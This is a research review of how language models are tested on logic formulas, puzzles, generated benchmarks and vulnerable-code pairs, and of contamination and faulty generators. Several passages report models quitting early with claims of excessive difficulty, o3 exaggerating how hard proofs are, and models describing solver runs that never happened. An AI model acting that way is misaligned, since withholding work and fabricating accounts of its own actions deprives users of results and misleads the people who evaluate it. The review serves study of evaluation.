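An important limit of the experiment is that the models' formulas had only 12 to 30 variables, where the solver's effort differed by much less than 51 times. Between 12 and 24 variables, the solver had just over three times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, on average. A larger difference in solver effort might have affected the models more consistently, although their accuracy on larger formulas might also have been too low to measure. Another limit is that ladders have some two-literal clauses at their corners, which a model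 can detect.

Every Tseitin formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is how often it answered "unsatisfiable". Differences in accuracy between formulas may therefore reflect how much each formula inclined a model towards that answer. Verma's relabelling test makes this more plausible, because Llama 3.3's verdicts changed when only names and order were changed. The accuracy comparison also used only general-purpose models, so its results may not apply to leading reasoning models.

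### Longer answers to easier formulas

A model might still write more before answering when a formula is difficult. Verma tested this by comparing the number of tokens in each answer with the solver's effort. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 used fewer on expanders (1,222.5) than on ladders (1,387), and Mistral showed no significant difference.

The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, also wrote less on expanders (a median of 8,385 tokens) than on ladders (9,998). With a limit of 32,768 and new, larger formulas, it wrote more on expanders, but the difference wasn't significant. Among the expanders in the first test, it wrote more on those that took the solver longer. This correlation disappeared when Verma controlled for the number of clauses, so the model may have been responding to the length of the formulas.

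Nemotron's answers were longest on the dense random formulas. All 28 of its usable answers for this family reached the 16,384-token limit, and only one was correct. These medians and correlations leave out answers that reached the limit, because their full length is unknown. They also don't show that the model used its tokens badly, since Verma didn't test whether extra tokens would have improved particular answers.

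### Where the two Tseitin studies differ

In *Beyond Clause Count*, a 2026 workshop paper, Tao Jiang and Shaowei Cai also used Tseitin formulas. They found that families with the same number of clauses but different graph structures could still differ substantially in difficulty for language models. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one label.

Both studies suggest that counting clauses is not enough to predict how a model will do. Jiang and Cai propose using proof complexity, which concerns how long a proof of unsatisfiability has to be, to understand failures. But Verma found no consistent link between models' errors and an ordering based on proof complexity.

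The results don't contradict each other, because Verma also found large differences between Tseitin families within each model. The comparisons also had different controls. Verma kept the number of variables and clause length nearly constant but reports that both varied in *Beyond Clause Count*, as did text length. Jiang and Cai left the comparison of individual formulas with solver effort for future work.

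### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A setting that makes problems harder may also make the answers longer. This was central to a 2025 dispute about puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves.

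Shojaee and colleagues asked the models for the full list of moves and checked it with a simulator. The reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed almost completely beyond a certain puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

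In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that listing the moves for 13 disks would take more than 80,000 tokens, at about ten per move, but most of the models were limited to 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

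The second objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a model that correctly said so would have been marked wrong. In a post quoted in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as satire, but this objection was correct.

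In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They argued that their main conclusion still held because models already failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. An output limit can't directly cause an error that early. Lawsen accepted that the failures began well before the limits, but argued that models ended their answers early without being cut off. This could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not illegal moves.

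A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi may be recalling it, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Even a model that knows the algorithm can make mistakes when carrying it out.

### Small errors in long answers

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often repeating legal moves back and forth.

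Even with shorter prompts, a model must get every move right. A model that makes a mistake on 0.5% of moves, however many disks there are, would complete 86% of 31-move solutions, 28% of 255-move solutions and 0.6% of 1,023-move solutions. Its accuracy would fall sharply as disks were added, even though each move was as easy as before.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments used ten disks labelled in random order and required only the first moves of the solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy followed the curve expected if small random errors accumulate, and the paper concludes that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning. Some of the Apple team's results fit a constant error rate less easily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

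The river-crossing results show most clearly that a larger puzzle can be easier for a model. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but requires almost no search.

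Shojaee and colleagues also found that puzzles that take more moves aren't always harder for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move river crossing. They suggest that river-crossing puzzles were rarer in its training data, and caution against using computational complexity alone to compare how hard different puzzles are for a model.

### When a model doesn't finish

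Missing answers also affected some of the earlier satisfiability results, such as those for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2-SAT benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues and for GPT-5 on matched pairs with 50 variables. If larger problems lead to longer answers, a fixed length limit cuts off more answers as problem size increases. This looks like a loss of reasoning ability even if every finished answer is right.

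Different token limits can also distort comparisons between models. Hazra and colleagues allowed DeepSeek R1 up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, while the other models had 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for their whole output. The higher limit probably doesn't explain all of R1's advantage, since the other models often gave up early instead of running out of tokens. They sometimes only outlined a method or suggested using a solver, especially for larger formulas. But the experiment can't separate the effect of R1's training from that of its higher limit.

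Some models decline to answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned an empty proof in its proof-writing tests, once with the explanation "problem too complex to resolve within given constraints", and that o3 often exaggerates how difficult these problems are. An empty proof doesn't show that the model couldn't have completed the task.

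Missing verdicts also affected Verma's results. Mistral gave no verdict on 58% of the satisfiable random formulas, so it scored only 38% on them. It was right on about nine in ten of those it answered, but a reader who saw only that score might wrongly conclude it was biased towards "unsatisfiable". GPT-OSS-120B gave no verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, and Verma left it out of the main comparison. Including it would have raised the combined ladder advantage only to 2.5 points.

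Researchers can report answers cut off by the output limit separately from other failures. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) examined 62 failures of a model trained to solve puzzles about strings of bits. In 30 of them, the model ran out of space before giving a result, and another 29 were errors in reasoning or search. A higher limit might have fixed many of the cut-off answers, but it would probably have done little for the errors in reasoning or search.

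### How designers can test a difficulty setting

The most direct way to test a difficulty setting is to change it while keeping the problem the same length. Verma's comparison nearly did this, and a small change to the graphs would make the lengths match exactly. Joining the ends of a ladder into a ring would give every point three lines. The resulting formula would have as many variables and clauses as one built from an expander with the same number of points, and every clause would have three literals. The ring should still be easy for a solver, because it can be split into two connected halves by cutting only four lines.

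Tseitin formulas also make good matched pairs. Switching the rule at one point between odd and even makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. This changes only the signs of literals in that point's clauses, and every variable still appears equally often with and without negation, so counting signs can't reveal the label. Pair accuracy on rings and expanders would show whether a model can distinguish the labels in each family, which Verma's verdicts on unsatisfiable formulas don't test.

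Raising some parameters, such as the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, always makes the answer longer. A designer could instead ask for something short, such as the position of the disks after a given number of moves. The model would still have to work out the position, but without printing every move. If it could use a formula for the position, it wouldn't need to work through the moves, so the short version may test a different skill.

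Designers should use an oracle to check that the problems have the intended labels or solutions at every setting, including the largest. This would have caught the impossible river crossings before any model was tested on them. For each setting and label, designers should also report how many answers were correct, wrong, cut off, timed out or withheld. They can then rerun some of the unfinished problems with a higher limit. If the fall in accuracy shifts to a larger setting, the original limit was causing part of it.

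Solver effort is still worth recording, but designers also need to measure difficulty on language models. They could run a pilot with several models, rank the settings by error rate among finished answers, and check the ranking on new problems and on models that weren't in the pilot. Models may be more likely to finish the easier problems, so the ranking is only trustworthy where most answers are complete. If the rankings for two models differ as sharply as those for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did on ladders and expanders, no single difficulty scale will fit both, and the designer should report each family separately.

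## Do newly generated problems stay a fair test once models train on such problems?

A generator can supply new problems for every test, so nobody can train a model on the exact questions. Developers can still train it on thousands of other problems from the same generator. Its score on new problems then still accurately measures how well it solves that generator's problems, but is weaker evidence that it can handle the same logic elsewhere.

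### What a fresh seed protects against

Memorised test items can raise scores a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on ordinary material plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while a version trained on a similar amount of clean material averaged 42.5%.

Test items also get into training data by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a generated logic benchmark, word for word in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. Generating new test puzzles from new seeds would have avoided the overlap.

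In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) proves that fresh problems are usually necessary. If a model may have trained on every available test item, and an evaluator sees only its answers to those items, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of inputs make up most of the distribution. Otherwise, the model could have memorized the test answers and still fail on everything else. Random 3-SAT is far from meeting this condition. With 75 variables, there are 540,200 possible clauses, and a formula near the satisfiability threshold contains about 320 of them, so the same formula will practically never come up twice.

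Other generators repeat problems more often. *LoGRA* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 candidate training problems from each of eight generators. For a sentence-reordering task, only 4,334 of the 5,000 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and problems that overlapped with the test.

Two problems can also differ in wording but have the same structure. In the 2-SAT benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues, the structure of an unsatisfiable cycle depends only on its length and how it divides into two chains. Cycles with 100 clauses have only 50 different structures, ignoring names, signs and order. A model trained on problems from this generator could soon see all of them.

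### What it doesn't protect against

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, using solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on that half and by 6.5 on the held-out half. Testing on newly generated puzzles would therefore have removed less than half of the gain. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half.

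The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, but some of those were poor comparisons. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was a set of science questions, so the model could have improved at logic puzzles in general without scoring higher on those questions.

Some designers of generators have claimed more for new problems than this evidence supports. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) write in *REASONING GYM* that generation "eliminates memorization concerns", and the March 2026 paper on *Reasoning Core* calls its data "immune to benchmark contamination". These claims hold for most individual items. Jiang and Zhai are more careful, noting that a model may still be familiar with the generator or have learned shortcuts for it.

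### The collections now used for training

Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This requires many problems that a program can check, and problem generators supply them.

Reasoning Gym has more than 100 problem generators in subjects from algebra to games. Stojanovski and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the model also improved on some tasks outside the training set. After training on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Part of these gains may come from learning to give answers in the required format. Training on generated mathematics problems also raised the model's score on MATH, a separate benchmark, from 48.5% to 58.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points.

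In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 base models on their dataset of the same name, which has 35 tasks. The table compares these models' scores, in percent, with those of the standard instruction-tuned versions. The first score column is for new problems from SynLogic's own tasks, and the 7B models were given easier problems than the 32B models.

| Model | SynLogic | KOR-Bench (logic) | BBH (mixed reasoning) | BBEH (harder successor to BBH) | MATH 500 |
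|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 38.6 | 62.7 | 12.4 | 76.4 |
| SynLogic-7B | 44.4 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12.0 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 17.5 | 82.2 |
| SynLogic-32B | 52.9 | 62.2 | 85.8 | 25.5 | 82.0 |

The trained models were 35 and 41 points ahead on SynLogic's own tasks, but at most 9.5 points ahead on other benchmarks. Some of those smaller gains may also reflect practice, because Liu and colleagues took some of SynLogic's tasks from BBH and BBEH. They checked that no training problem was identical to a test problem, but that doesn't rule out practice on the same kind of problem.

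*PuzzleClone* (2025) reports a similar jump after reinforcement learning, from 14.5% to 66.0% on its own puzzles. Anyone who saw only that score could easily overestimate how much the model's general reasoning had improved.

Reasoning Core had grown to 50 problem generators by August 2026. It is mainly meant for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The August 2026 paper on *Reasoning Core* compares four collections, each making up 20% of the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model. With Reasoning Core, the score on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. The score on the algorithmic part of BBH rose from 43.6% to 45.3%, while each of the other three collections, including Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, lowered it. Training on generated problems can therefore improve performance on other benchmarks, but the effect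 depends heavily on the collection and the benchmark.

The need to write generators by hand may soon stop limiting the supply of new problems. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a system that creates generators and answer checkers automatically. Training on the system's problems raised scores by a relative 14% on BBH and 27% on BBEH.

### Training on satisfiability

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on formulas with 3 to 8 variables. They then tested it on formulas with 3 to 16 variables, in percent:

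| Training task | Find a witness, mathematical notation | Find a witness, story | Satisfy as many clauses as possible, mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Witness, mathematical notation | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| Witness, story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| Witness, both formats | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| As many clauses as possible, mathematical notation | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |

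The gain in mathematical notation can't come from verdict bias, because the model had to produce a valid assignment. The gain also extended to larger formulas. Only 43% of the test formulas had 8 variables or fewer, so the model must have solved at least 49% of the larger ones to reach 70.8% overall.

But the improvement depended on the notation. The same training lowered the score from 4.4% to 0.6% on story problems with the same underlying formulas. Testing only on new formulas in mathematical notation would have suggested a large gain in reasoning without revealing this failure. Training on both formats raised the story score, but only to 10.5%.

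Training helped somewhat outside satisfiability. The model trained on witnesses in mathematical notation improved from 75.7% to 79.2% on a general mathematics test. Its gain on a set of competition problems was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Training on order

Jiang and Zhai used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-9B on 45,600 examples of their ordering problems. The examples used six pairs of terms, such as "left" and "right", but not "in front of" and "behind". The model reached 100% accuracy on the terms it was trained on, but its accuracy with "in front of" and "behind" rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%.

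Reinforcement learning transferred much better. Training used 19 pairs of terms, none about positions in a line, and raised accuracy to 81.2% on the original problems and 75.1% on the reworded ones. Across twelve pairs of terms left out of training, average accuracy on the original problems rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally better.

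The model probably learned little that was new. In this form of reinforcement learning, it answers each prompt four times and learns only when some answers earn a higher reward than others, which happened in 28 of 600 training steps.

Measurements inside the model suggest that training made it use information it already had. Before training, the model answered yes 96% of the time on problems with up to 32 people, even though a simple classifier could often read the correct answer from the model's internal state. Training hardly changed the model's general preference for yes, which fell from 1.58 to 1.37 on the scale of its raw output scores, but the part of the output that depended on the correct answer grew from 0.63 to 3.60.

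This improvement didn't extend well to lines longer than the 16 to 128 people the model had trained on. With 256 or more people, its answers to the two versions of a problem agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it answered yes. Training here carried over to new words but poorly to larger problems. In SATQuest, it carried over to larger problems but not to new formats, so a test for trained models needs to vary both size and format.

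### A shortcut that new seeds can't reveal

Each problem from Jiang and Zhai's generator begins with a list of the people's names. An early version of the generator wrote this list in the order the people stood, so a model could answer by checking which name came first in the list, without reading any of the statements.

A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on these problems scored at least 99% on new ones at every size up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the names, it scored 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the reworded version, compared with 56.9% and 63.3% for the same model without this training. Even without this training, the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with the names in order and 77.3% with them shuffled.

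Several of the usual checks would have missed this flaw. Problems generated with new seeds or at larger sizes contained the same clue. The model scored 99.9% on reworded problems as long as the names stayed in order. A matched pair that reversed the line would have reversed the list too, so the model would have answered both problems correctly. Only a change that made the order of the list differ from the correct order could expose the shortcut.

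### When a model may run code

A model with access to a computer can solve most of these problems without searching for a solution itself. A formula with 16 variables has 65,536 possible assignments, and a short program can try them all in seconds. For larger formulas, the model can call the same kind of solver that produced the label.

This is a useful ability, and the test can still be difficult. If the formula is written as a story, the model has to translate it correctly before the solver can help. But the score then mainly measures translation and programming. Settings meant to make the search harder, such as clause density, matter much less.

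A benchmark should therefore state whether models may run code, which solvers and other software they can use, whether they have internet access, and how much time they get. If it allows tools, it should report scores with and without them. If it bans tools, the testers should disable them rather than tell the model not to use them, and confirm that a company's service isn't running code in the background.

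A model's own account of whether it used tools isn't reliable. Zhao and colleagues allowed no tools in their tests, yet some answers described solver runs that never happened. To study these, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify errors on 80 tasks and checked a tenth of its labels by hand. The share of o3-mini's answers with invented checks or rules rose from 10.3% on tasks that were easy for a solver to 69.2% on the hardest. This category also included false statements that a clause was satisfied, so some of these cases may have been ordinary mistakes. A log of the programs that ran would show whether a model had used a solver.

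### Errors in the generators

A generated problem can also come with a wrong answer. In an August 2026 paper, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler audited their own collection, Reasoning Core, along with Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. They had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 review the code and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt easy sample problems. People then checked the suspected errors and reproduced the confirmed ones.

They found serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators, all of which occurred with the default settings. The faults arose at different stages:

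| Stage | Task | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Futoshiki, a number puzzle (SynLogic) | The "greater than" and "less than" signs are random, so with four signs only 6.25% of stored solutions obey them all |
| Wording | Powers (Reasoning Gym) | The prompt shows −2², but the program computes (−2)² |
| Target | Minesweeper (SynLogic) | The prompt asks for every square that must hold a mine, but the stored answer can leave some out |
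| Label | Syllogisms (Reasoning Gym) | The program accepts some invalid arguments, such as "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" |
| Scoring | Game of Life (Reasoning Gym) | Any answer that isn't blank gets full marks |

These counts don't show that Reasoning Core is more reliable. Its developers had repeatedly corrected their own generators before the comparison, and they knew which collection they were checking. The faults were also found in particular versions of the software, so later versions may not have them.

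Attempting sample problems can't reveal every kind of fault. The researchers investigated answers that got less than full marks, but the Game of Life scorer gives full marks to almost everything. Finding that fault requires reading the code or submitting answers known to be wrong. The paper recommends testing scorers with wrong labels and nonsense.

Training can make such errors harder to notice. Training on the syllogism task rewards a model for accepting some invalid arguments. The model then scores higher on new problems from the same generator than a model that correctly rejects such arguments, so some of its apparent improvement in reasoning comes from learning the generator's mistake.

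These faults may have affected the experiment in *LoGRA*, which trained and tested a 27-billion-parameter model on the same eight Reasoning Gym tasks. Two of the tasks, about counting rectangles and the board game Go, are on the list of serious faults. Two others reject valid answers that differ from the stored one. The researchers chose tasks on which models had middling scores, which faulty scoring can produce. If their version of the software had these faults, some of the improvement may have come from learning which answers the scorer accepts.

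### Keeping the test ahead of the training

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends keeping some test items private, checking for contamination and using generated tasks to keep a benchmark up to date. It also warns that a widely used benchmark gradually shapes the methods developers choose, even if nobody trains on its items. Designers of a generated benchmark can hold back more than individual items, but the stronger measures make scores harder to compare over time.

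| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secret seeds | Memorised items | Practice and shortcuts specific to the generator | Almost none if the settings stay the same |
| Larger sizes | Methods that work only on small problems | Shortcuts that work at any size | Low if old sizes stay in the test |
| Private parameter ranges | Methods fitted to the published settings | Shortcuts that work at all settings | Low until the range leaks and has to change |
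| A held-out generator for the same logic | Dependence on one program's wording, clues or errors | Clues that both generators share | Moderate, because the two may differ in difficulty |
| A new problem family | Skills limited to the old family | Practice on public problems that resemble the new ones | High, because old and new scores measure different tasks |

*DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, comes with a fixed benchmark that developers are asked not to optimise for directly. Using the same tasks for every model makes scores easy to compare. But these tasks are public and within the range of problems the generator can produce, so the fairness of the test still depends on developers keeping them out of training.

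Larger problem sizes are probably the easiest useful addition, provided nothing else changes at the same time. In Jiang and Zhai's test with 2,048 people, something else did change. A held-out generator is more work, but it would be the most direct test for flaws like the ordered list of names. A different team should write it from a description of the logic, without copying the original code.

To keep scores comparable over time, designers could leave one version of the generator unchanged, keep its seeds secret, and add new generators alongside it. They could then test the same group of models on problems from the old and new generators. Some of these models should have downloadable weights, because companies may withdraw the others. If every model does worse on a new generator, its problems are probably harder. If one model's score falls much more than the others', that model may have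 been trained on problems from the old generator.

The clearest evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training, as Zhao and colleagues did. Outside researchers can't usually do this with commercial models, whose developers rarely say which generators they used. If developers published the generators, versions and parameter ranges in their training data, benchmark designers could choose a test the model hadn't been trained for.

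## Do the designs and the results carry over to other tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from logical formulas, which few people need a language model to solve, so it matters mainly if it carries over to other tasks. A model's score on formulas might predict how well it does on those tasks. Separately, matched pairs might work as a test in other subjects, even if the scores there are quite different.

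### The upper-limit argument

Zhang, Chen and Chen argue that satisfiability scores set an upper limit on performance in many other tasks, including scheduling, packing and finding security flaws in programs. They describe a system that works in three steps:

1. Translate the task into one or more formulas.
2. Decide whether each formula is satisfiable.
3. Translate the result back into an answer to the task.

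If the translations are exact, the system can be right only when its verdicts in step 2 are right. Translation mistakes would normally lower its score further, although on a yes/no question a bad translation and a wrong verdict can together produce the right answer.

The argument holds for a system that works this way, but it has two gaps when applied to language models. First, the limit depends on the formulas that step 2 receives, which may be much easier than random 3-SAT. For example, a shift schedule whose constraints each involve only two things can become a 2-SAT formula, and GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables. Its poor results on random 3-SAT with 50 variables therefore don't imply a limit on that kind of scheduling.

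The other gap is that a model may use a different method, such as solving a pigeonhole problem by counting instead of working through the formula. The limit doesn't apply to a model that uses shortcuts either. Zhang, Chen and Chen partly allow for this by applying the argument to models that reason about a task's actual constraints, and treat the limit as a hypothesis to test.

### The same pairs as graphs and packing problems

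For the test, they translated their matched 3-SAT pairs into two other problems. One was vertex cover, which asks whether a given number of points in a graph is enough to touch every line. The textbook translation works like this:

- Each variable becomes two points joined by a line, one for the variable and one for its negation.
- Each clause becomes a triangle with one corner for each literal.
- A line joins each corner to the point for its literal.

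With *N* variables and *L* clauses, the question is whether *N* + 2*L* points can touch every line. Touching every line takes at least one point from each variable's pair and two corners of each triangle, which already adds up to *N* + 2*L*. This leaves out the third corner of each triangle, so the literal's point must touch the line between them. The chosen points therefore give every clause a true literal, and *N* + 2*L* points are enough exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Flipping a literal in the formula moves one end of one line, so the graphs before and after the flip also form a matched pair.

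GPT-5's pair accuracy at 25 variables was 0.79 on the formulas but about 0.27 on the graphs, barely above the 0.25 expected from coin flips. So it got at least one of the two graphs wrong for at least about two-thirds of the pairs it got right as formulas. DeepSeek's reasoning model showed a similar drop, and most other models were near chance on vertex cover.

Some of the drop may be due to length, since the textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a graph with 350 points and 625 lines.

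The upper-limit hypothesis predicts the higher score on formulas, but this translation turns formulas into graphs. In that direction, the three-step argument makes the score on vertex cover the upper limit, because a system that decides formulas by turning them into graphs can't do better on the formulas than on the graphs. GPT-5 did much better on the formulas, presumably because it doesn't solve them that way. The argument therefore supports few conclusions about a model unless there is evidence that the model uses the translation.

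The second translation turned each formula into a three-dimensional packing problem that has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Reasoning models again had higher pair accuracy on the formulas.

### How much agreement could come from bias?

Zhang, Chen and Chen also checked how often a model gave the same verdict on a formula and on its translation into a vertex cover or packing problem. Pooled over all models, the verdicts matched 75.3% of the time for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. When they differed, the verdict on the formula was the correct one in 73% of cases for vertex cover and 53% for packing. Accuracy was therefore about 11 percentage points higher on formulas than on vertex cover problems, but only about one point higher than on packing problems.

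They take the high agreement as evidence that models apply stable decision rules across representations. But verdict bias also produces agreement. If a model answers "satisfiable" at random, with probability *q* for formulas and *r* for translations, its verdicts match with probability

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

A program that outputs "satisfiable" 86% of the time in both forms would give matching answers 76% of the time. At 89%, its answers would match 80% of the time. Most of the models had a strong bias towards "satisfiable" on formulas, so bias alone could plausibly explain agreement at these levels.

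Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the verdict rates:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If a model said "satisfiable" 70% of the time in both forms, the agreement expected by chance would be 58%, and an observed agreement of 75.3% would give a κ of 0.41. If it said "satisfiable" 86% of the time, κ would be about zero. Reporting κ for each model would show whether its verdicts on individual problems carried over more often than chance would predict.

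### Scores on other hard problems

3-SAT, vertex cover and many scheduling problems are NP-complete, which means each can be translated efficiently into any of the others and no known method solves all cases quickly. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 such problems. Each has an easier version that differs in one structural detail, such as 2-SAT for 3-SAT. The models had to write a Python program for each problem. The table gives the percentage of problem statements for which the program passed every test.

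| Model | 3-SAT | Job-shop scheduling | Three-way matching | Average over 12 NP-complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | 87.4 | 78.4 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.4 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7 | 6.0 | 73.5 | 25.0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost three times as high on job-shop scheduling as on 3-SAT. Gemma 3 27B had the highest 3-SAT score in the table but the lowest average. The 3-SAT scores in this table were therefore neither an upper limit on scores for other tasks nor a reliable way to rank the models.

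This is weaker evidence about models that solve problems without running code. The test cases also differ between problems. Sayeedi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each problem statement until a panel of other models failed, which may have made some problems harder than others. About a fifth of the failures on NP-complete problems were crashes from malformed or incomplete code, which have little to do with satisfiability.

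Scores can change a lot even when the task stays the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, rewrote mathematics, logic and programming problems without changing their answers. Eight models scored 43.7–63.6% on the original wording and 80.0–86.4% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved any version of it. Extra attempts raise such a score by chance, but repeating the original problem or paraphrasing it freely raised scores much less. If rewording has this much effect, translating a formula into a graph could easily change a score for reasons unrelated to logic.

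### What a matched pair needs

Matched pairs can be useful in another subject even if satisfiability scores don't predict performance in it. Zhang, Chen and Chen say such pairs require a reliable way to determine the label and a small edit that reverses it.

Graph colouring meets both conditions. The task is to give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Four points with five lines between them can be coloured this way, but adding the sixth line makes it impossible. For larger graphs, a designer can translate the problem into a formula and use a solver to find the label. On graphs with 30 points, GPT-5's pair accuracy was 0.60, so it could often tell the two members of a pair apart.

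Adding a line can give away the label, just as deleting a clause can, but moving a line avoids this.

### Vulnerable and patched code

Security fixes provide ready-made pairs, because the old version of a program function has a flaw and the new one doesn't. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, collected 5,480 such pairs for their dataset PrimeVul, keeping only those whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

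The labels were harder to get right. Earlier datasets usually labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although a fix often includes unrelated changes. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in each of several datasets and found that only 24% of those from the widely used CodeXGLUE were labelled correctly. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if a public vulnerability database points to it. The first rule raised label accuracy to 86%, and the second to 92%.

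The full PrimeVul test set shows the effect of the class prior on accuracy. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PrimeVul, was 97.0% accurate, but always answering "not vulnerable" would have been 97.3% accurate. On the pairs, StarCoder2 got both versions right in only 2.3% of cases and called both safe in 88.3%.

GPT-4 did best, labeling both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs when it reasoned step by step. Ding and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which scored 22.7%. But GPT-4 got both versions wrong in only 8.3% of pairs, which is 4.6 points lower, with a 95% margin of about 3.8 points. It could probably detect a few of the fixes, but it called both versions vulnerable in more than half of the pairs.

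Newer models haven't done much better. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got 7–18% of the pairs right. The highest published result Cichoń and Dmitruk cite is 64%, from a multi-agent system that first writes a specification of what the code should do.

These low scores are harder to interpret than failures on formulas. If 8–14% of the vulnerable labels are wrong, even a perfect model would miss about that share of pairs, but the tested models missed far more. A more serious problem is that whether a function is safe may depend on code elsewhere, such as whether another function has already checked its input. Ding and colleagues accept that some functions may be impossible to judge alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that nobody has measured how well people do on the pairs in their study.

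Cichoń and Dmitruk found that models' internal states contain more information about which version of a function is vulnerable than their verdicts do. Across 67 models, a simple classifier trained on these states picked out the vulnerable version in a median of 78% of pairs with nearly equal lengths. The written verdicts of six models, compared in the same way, picked out the vulnerable version in only 50–57% of all pairs. The classifier may have learned to recognize added safety checks, because its median fell to 55% on pairs where the fix had made the function shorter.

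A model can also reach a correct verdict on code through incorrect reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that 30.3% of the correct verdicts from ten models came with incorrect reasoning. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

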